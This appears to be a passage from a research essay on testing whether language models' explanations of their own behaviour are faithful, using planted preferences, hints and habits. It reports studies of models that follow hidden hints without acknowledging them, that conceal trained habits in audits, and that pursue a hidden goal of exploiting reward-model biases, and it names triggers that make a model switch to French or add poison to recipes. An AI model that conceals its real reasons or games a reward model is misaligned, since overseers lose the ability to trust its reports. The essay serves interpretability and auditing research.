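A predictor given the false explanation is right 90 times out of 100. One that always predicts the same answer is right 65 times, so the false explanation has a normalised gain of 0.71. Such results are likely with real records because people's education and occupation tend to be correlated. The method that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses to keep its inputs natural also preserves some of these correlations.

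An explanation can help without naming any cause. Predictors often expected a change where there was none, and a confident tone might be enough to correct them. In the same study, explanations with high stated confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points, and those with low stated confidence raised it by 4.5. Nobody has separated the effect of the reasons from that of the tone, but a tester could do so by having another model remove the reasons and keep the expressions of certainty.

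In the income example, only the ten records in which one of the two fields differs can show that the explanation is false. A tester who suspects a rival cause should therefore report accuracy on such records separately. If the data contains too few of them, the tester should change one field at a time, as in a test of necessity.

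## Checking self-reports against known causes

The explanation in the income example was easy to recognise as false because the example specified that the model used education alone. A tester can also know the cause of a real model's behaviour by planting it. The tester makes a chosen factor drive the behaviour, asks the model to describe or explain that behaviour, and checks whether the reply names the factor. This tests causal accuracy directly. Babu and colleagues also planted causes by putting policies into prompts, but a model can copy a policy it can still read, so a harder test puts the cause in the model's weights.

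### People explaining choices they did not make

Psychologists checked self-reports against known causes long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. The result shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which shoppers it influenced, since some would have chosen that pair anyway. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about.

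*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can show when an individual gives a false reason. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographed faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

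Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found the explanations for swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some of these explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Others cited features that only the chosen face had, such as a smile when the person was now holding a photo of a solemn face.

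Johansson and colleagues count the smile as a truthful report, but they knew only which face the person had chosen, not what had caused the choice. A record of the choice can refute a stated reason but can't confirm it. People may also notice more than they mention, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence of this from pupil measurements.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapts the trick to 15 language models by telling each one that it preferred the response it had rejected. Unlike Johansson's participants, however, the models can look up their real choices, which stay in the conversation.

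A model can also explain a choice that had no reason behind it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options. The model made no hidden choice when told to, and its later answers varied across the ten. Whichever answer it gave, its explanation fitted that answer. When the researchers wrote a secret choice and a reason for it into the context beforehand, the model gave that reason.

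### Planted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted causes in a model's weights. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. The character always preferred the option with the higher score:

score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

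Each o is a rescaled attribute of the option, and each w is a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned and, in separate conversations, asked the models to state them.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
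| --- | --- | --- |
| planted and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| learned and stated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| learned weights and those stated by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| learned and stated weights, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the 0.54, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the original model's guesses were nearly useless. The models also couldn't infer the weights from earlier choices, because each report came from a fresh conversation. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

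The reports are still far from complete, because a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the learned weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect, because the models could have learned matching descriptions as a side effect of learning to make the choices.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, whose parameters they could examine. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose correctly, with correlations of about 0.9 between planted and learned weights. Only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately, and the models with four and eight billion parameters ended up stating weights that correlated negatively with their own choices.

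With better training settings, the largest model produced a useful contrast between two moments in the same training run:

| Training step | Planted and learned weights | Learned and stated weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had no training in reporting at either point. A tester who stopped at step 1,000 would have found that the model made the choices well but could hardly describe how. The 0.83 is evidence that accurate reporting is possible, not that it is typical, because Atkinson and colleagues selected the settings from 15 trials partly for accurate reporting. In a similar search with Gemma models, every run that learned the choices well had a reporting correlation either above 0.8 or below 0.3.

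The training had altered only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to each layer. To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers one after another, starting from either end, and noted when the choices and reports stopped matching the planted weights. This happened five to six layers earlier in the network in the model from step 3,000 than in the model from step 1,000. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for existing verbal abilities in later layers to use it.

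A further experiment supports this. The 14-billion-parameter model had failed to report accurately when the adapter covered all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come simply from having fewer weights to train.

They also measured whether the same parts of the adapter mattered for choosing and for reporting. In 32 pairs of adapters, the similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This is evidence that accurate reports draw on the same stored preference as the choices, which accuracy alone can't show, but the two groups' scores overlap, so the measure can't classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues mention a possible "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are right but don't come from the process they describe.

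### Planted habits

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of broader tendencies, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky decisions. When asked how they were disposed to choose between two lotteries, the models answered "Risk-seeking", although their training had included examples of the behaviour but no description of it.

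The mechanism may be very simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, reproduces the full effect. A constant push towards risk could influence both the model's choices and the words it uses about itself. The self-description would then be true and share a cause with the behaviour, without the model having inspected its own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* instead interprets a similar result as a sign that the reports are partly introspective.

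Models are worse at reporting habits that appear only under narrow conditions. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied seven such habits in Qwen3-14B, including replying in French after a rare string of characters and slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. They compared two kinds of adapter that make a model describe its habits:

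- Introspection adapters, which Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained across hundreds of models with known habits and then attached to new ones.
- SAR, an adapter trained separately for each model. While the model describes itself, SAR strengthens the activation pattern that distinguishes its fine-tuning prompts from ordinary prompts.

Each model answered each of 100 general questions about itself five times. On average, SAR produced at least one correct report on 66% of the questions and the introspection adapter on 39%. These figures overstate the reliability of a single reply. If all questions were equally hard and the five replies independent, a rate of 66% would require only 19% of replies to be correct.

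False reports were common with both SAR and the introspection adapter. Of all replies, 29% with SAR and 59% with the adapter claimed a distinctive habit the model didn't have. The results were also hard to predict. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but on none for the model that switched entirely to French. On a control model with no hidden habit, most of the adapter's wrong replies described invented quirks.

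Reports that named the right behaviour often gave a false condition for it. A model might correctly report that it switches to French but add that it does so when greeted in Spanish. Kutsyk and Zieliński counted such a reply as a success because they scored only the behaviour. A high score therefore shows that a model describes its behaviour accurately, but not that it identifies the trigger that causes it.

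Because SAR uses the fine-tuning data, its reports might describe the data rather than the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked this by training SAR adapters for five stages of the French-switching model. SAR produced correct reports for at most 8% of the questions before the model had properly learned the habit, and for more than half once it had. The data was the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

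Shenoy and colleagues also tested their adapter on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models that have concerning habits and have learned not to admit them. An AI investigator identified the habit in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, though it could make ten guesses per model. They also tested a model with 52 habits that all served one hidden goal, exploiting the biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training). The adapter revealed 16 of the habits but never the goal, so an auditor would have had true descriptions of those habits without the explanation that connects them.

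### Planted hints

For a single decision, the tester can plant a hint in the question. One example from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) is "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." If the model changes its answer to C because of this sentence, a faithful explanation should mention the professor.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known by showing that biasing features could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

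Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six types of hint on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also depends on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in the models' reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 55.4% of cases had an acknowledgement only in the reasoning. Someone who asks for a model's reasons and sees only its answer may therefore miss a cause that the model wrote in its reasoning.

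Newer models still follow hints without acknowledging them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could normally answer and hid a wrong answer in the formatting around each question. Every model chose that answer more often with the hint than without it. To measure concealment, they took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same answer without the hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the open models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

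Concealment mostly disappeared when the model had to solve a calculation to decode the hint. Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it nearly always disclosed them. One reason is that a model that can't solve the calculation without writing it out ends up including the hint in its reasoning. But Dhoot and colleagues found that models also tended to mention hints they could have decoded without writing out the calculation.

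Subtracting the answers a model would have given anyway matters because an answer that matches a hint may have another cause. Suppose a model picks C on 10 of 100 questions without a hint and on 40 with one. If the hint never turns the model away from C, it caused 30 of the 40 answers. Suppose also that 24 of the 40 explanations omit the hint, an apparent omission rate of 60%. The true rate, among the 30 answers the hint caused, could be as low as 47% (14/30) if the explanations for the other ten all omit the hint, or as high as 80% (24/30) if none of them do.

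The same problem affects *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026). They gave 15 open models signs of a user's preference, such as emails that suggested a political leaning, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. This is stricter than checking for a mention, since a model can mention a preference without acknowledging that it acted on it. Every model stated the decision more often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the preference came in the user's message than when a tool returned it.

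However, only 43% to 58% of the answers Gema and colleagues analysed agreed with the preference. Each scenario had versions for both sides, so a model that took sides at random would agree about half the time. They included only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue, so the cue may well explain why the model took a position at all, but not necessarily which side it took.

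### Behaviours nobody planted

A planted habit is usually recent, fairly strong and separate from the rest of what the model learned. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether this matters with two habits. The model reported them in 22% and 26% of replies when the researchers added them after training the introspection adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when they had been in the model all along. Two habits aren't many, but the drop suggests that success with planted habits overstates how well a model will report its ordinary ones.

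Plunkett and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Training models to report planted preferences correctly also improved their reports on preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But common sense could again explain this. A model that prefers quiet condos because most people do can state that preference without knowing anything about itself. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this is why most of their untrained models reported better than chance. A tester would need to compare the model's reports with another model's guesses about it before concluding that the improvement came from access to its own preferences.

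A tester can sometimes check a reason they did not plant by changing the fact it cites and asking the model again. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) used questions where models chose between candidates and said they rejected one because its profile lacked a certain fact, such as a date of death. Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. Across six open models, the odds that a model changed its choice were 3.57 times as high as when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of the same length, with an interval from 1.54 to 8.26.

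The stated reason therefore had some influence. But the irrelevant sentence also changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when it was added to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Any extra text about the rejected candidate seems to improve that candidate's chances, so without this control a tester would overestimate the effect of the missing fact.

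### Adding a reproduction test

A tester can run both checks on one model. Suppose the tester takes a model that normally answers at length and trains a copy to answer short questions briefly. In the training data, hurried users are equally common among short and long questions, so hurry can't become a cause by accident. The tester asks the copy why some of its answers are short, then gives the copy's reply to the original model, which is a good receiver because it doesn't already have the habit. The test questions should cover all four combinations of question length and hurry.

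| Names question length? | Receiver shows the trained habit? | What the tester can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | the description is true, and detailed enough to act on |
| yes | no | the receiver can't use the description, or the description leaves something out |
| no | yes | the text is sufficient for the habit but the explanation is wrong |
| no | no | the description fails both checks |

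If a description names the right cause but doesn't reproduce the habit, the tester can give the receiver a correct and complete description of the planted rule. If that description doesn't reproduce the habit either, the problem is with the receiver.

Planted preferences allow a more exact comparison, because the accuracy of the stated weights predicts how well they should reproduce the choices. If the attributes vary equally and independently, and the correlation r is close to the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, a receiver that applied the stated weights perfectly would agree with the trained model on a share of choices equal to

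1 − arccos(r) / π

For the model that Atkinson and colleagues trained, this gives 58% at step 1,000 and 81% at step 3,000, compared with 50% for guessing. If a receiver given the stated weights from step 3,000 agreed on only 65% of choices, errors in those weights would explain the drop from 100% to 81%, and the receiver's difficulty in applying them would explain the drop from 81% to 65%.

By planting many causes, the tester can also estimate how often this model's descriptions name the true cause when they reproduce the behaviour. Suppose the tester plants 40 different causes, each in its own copy of the model, and 25 of the resulting descriptions reproduce the behaviour. If 10 of those 25 name the planted cause, the rate is 40%. The tester could use that rate as a rough guide to descriptions of the model's ordinary behaviour, provided the planted causes are similar to the causes of that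 behaviour. The planted causes should therefore include weak causes, causes with a trigger, and causes with a plausible rival, as hurry was for question length.
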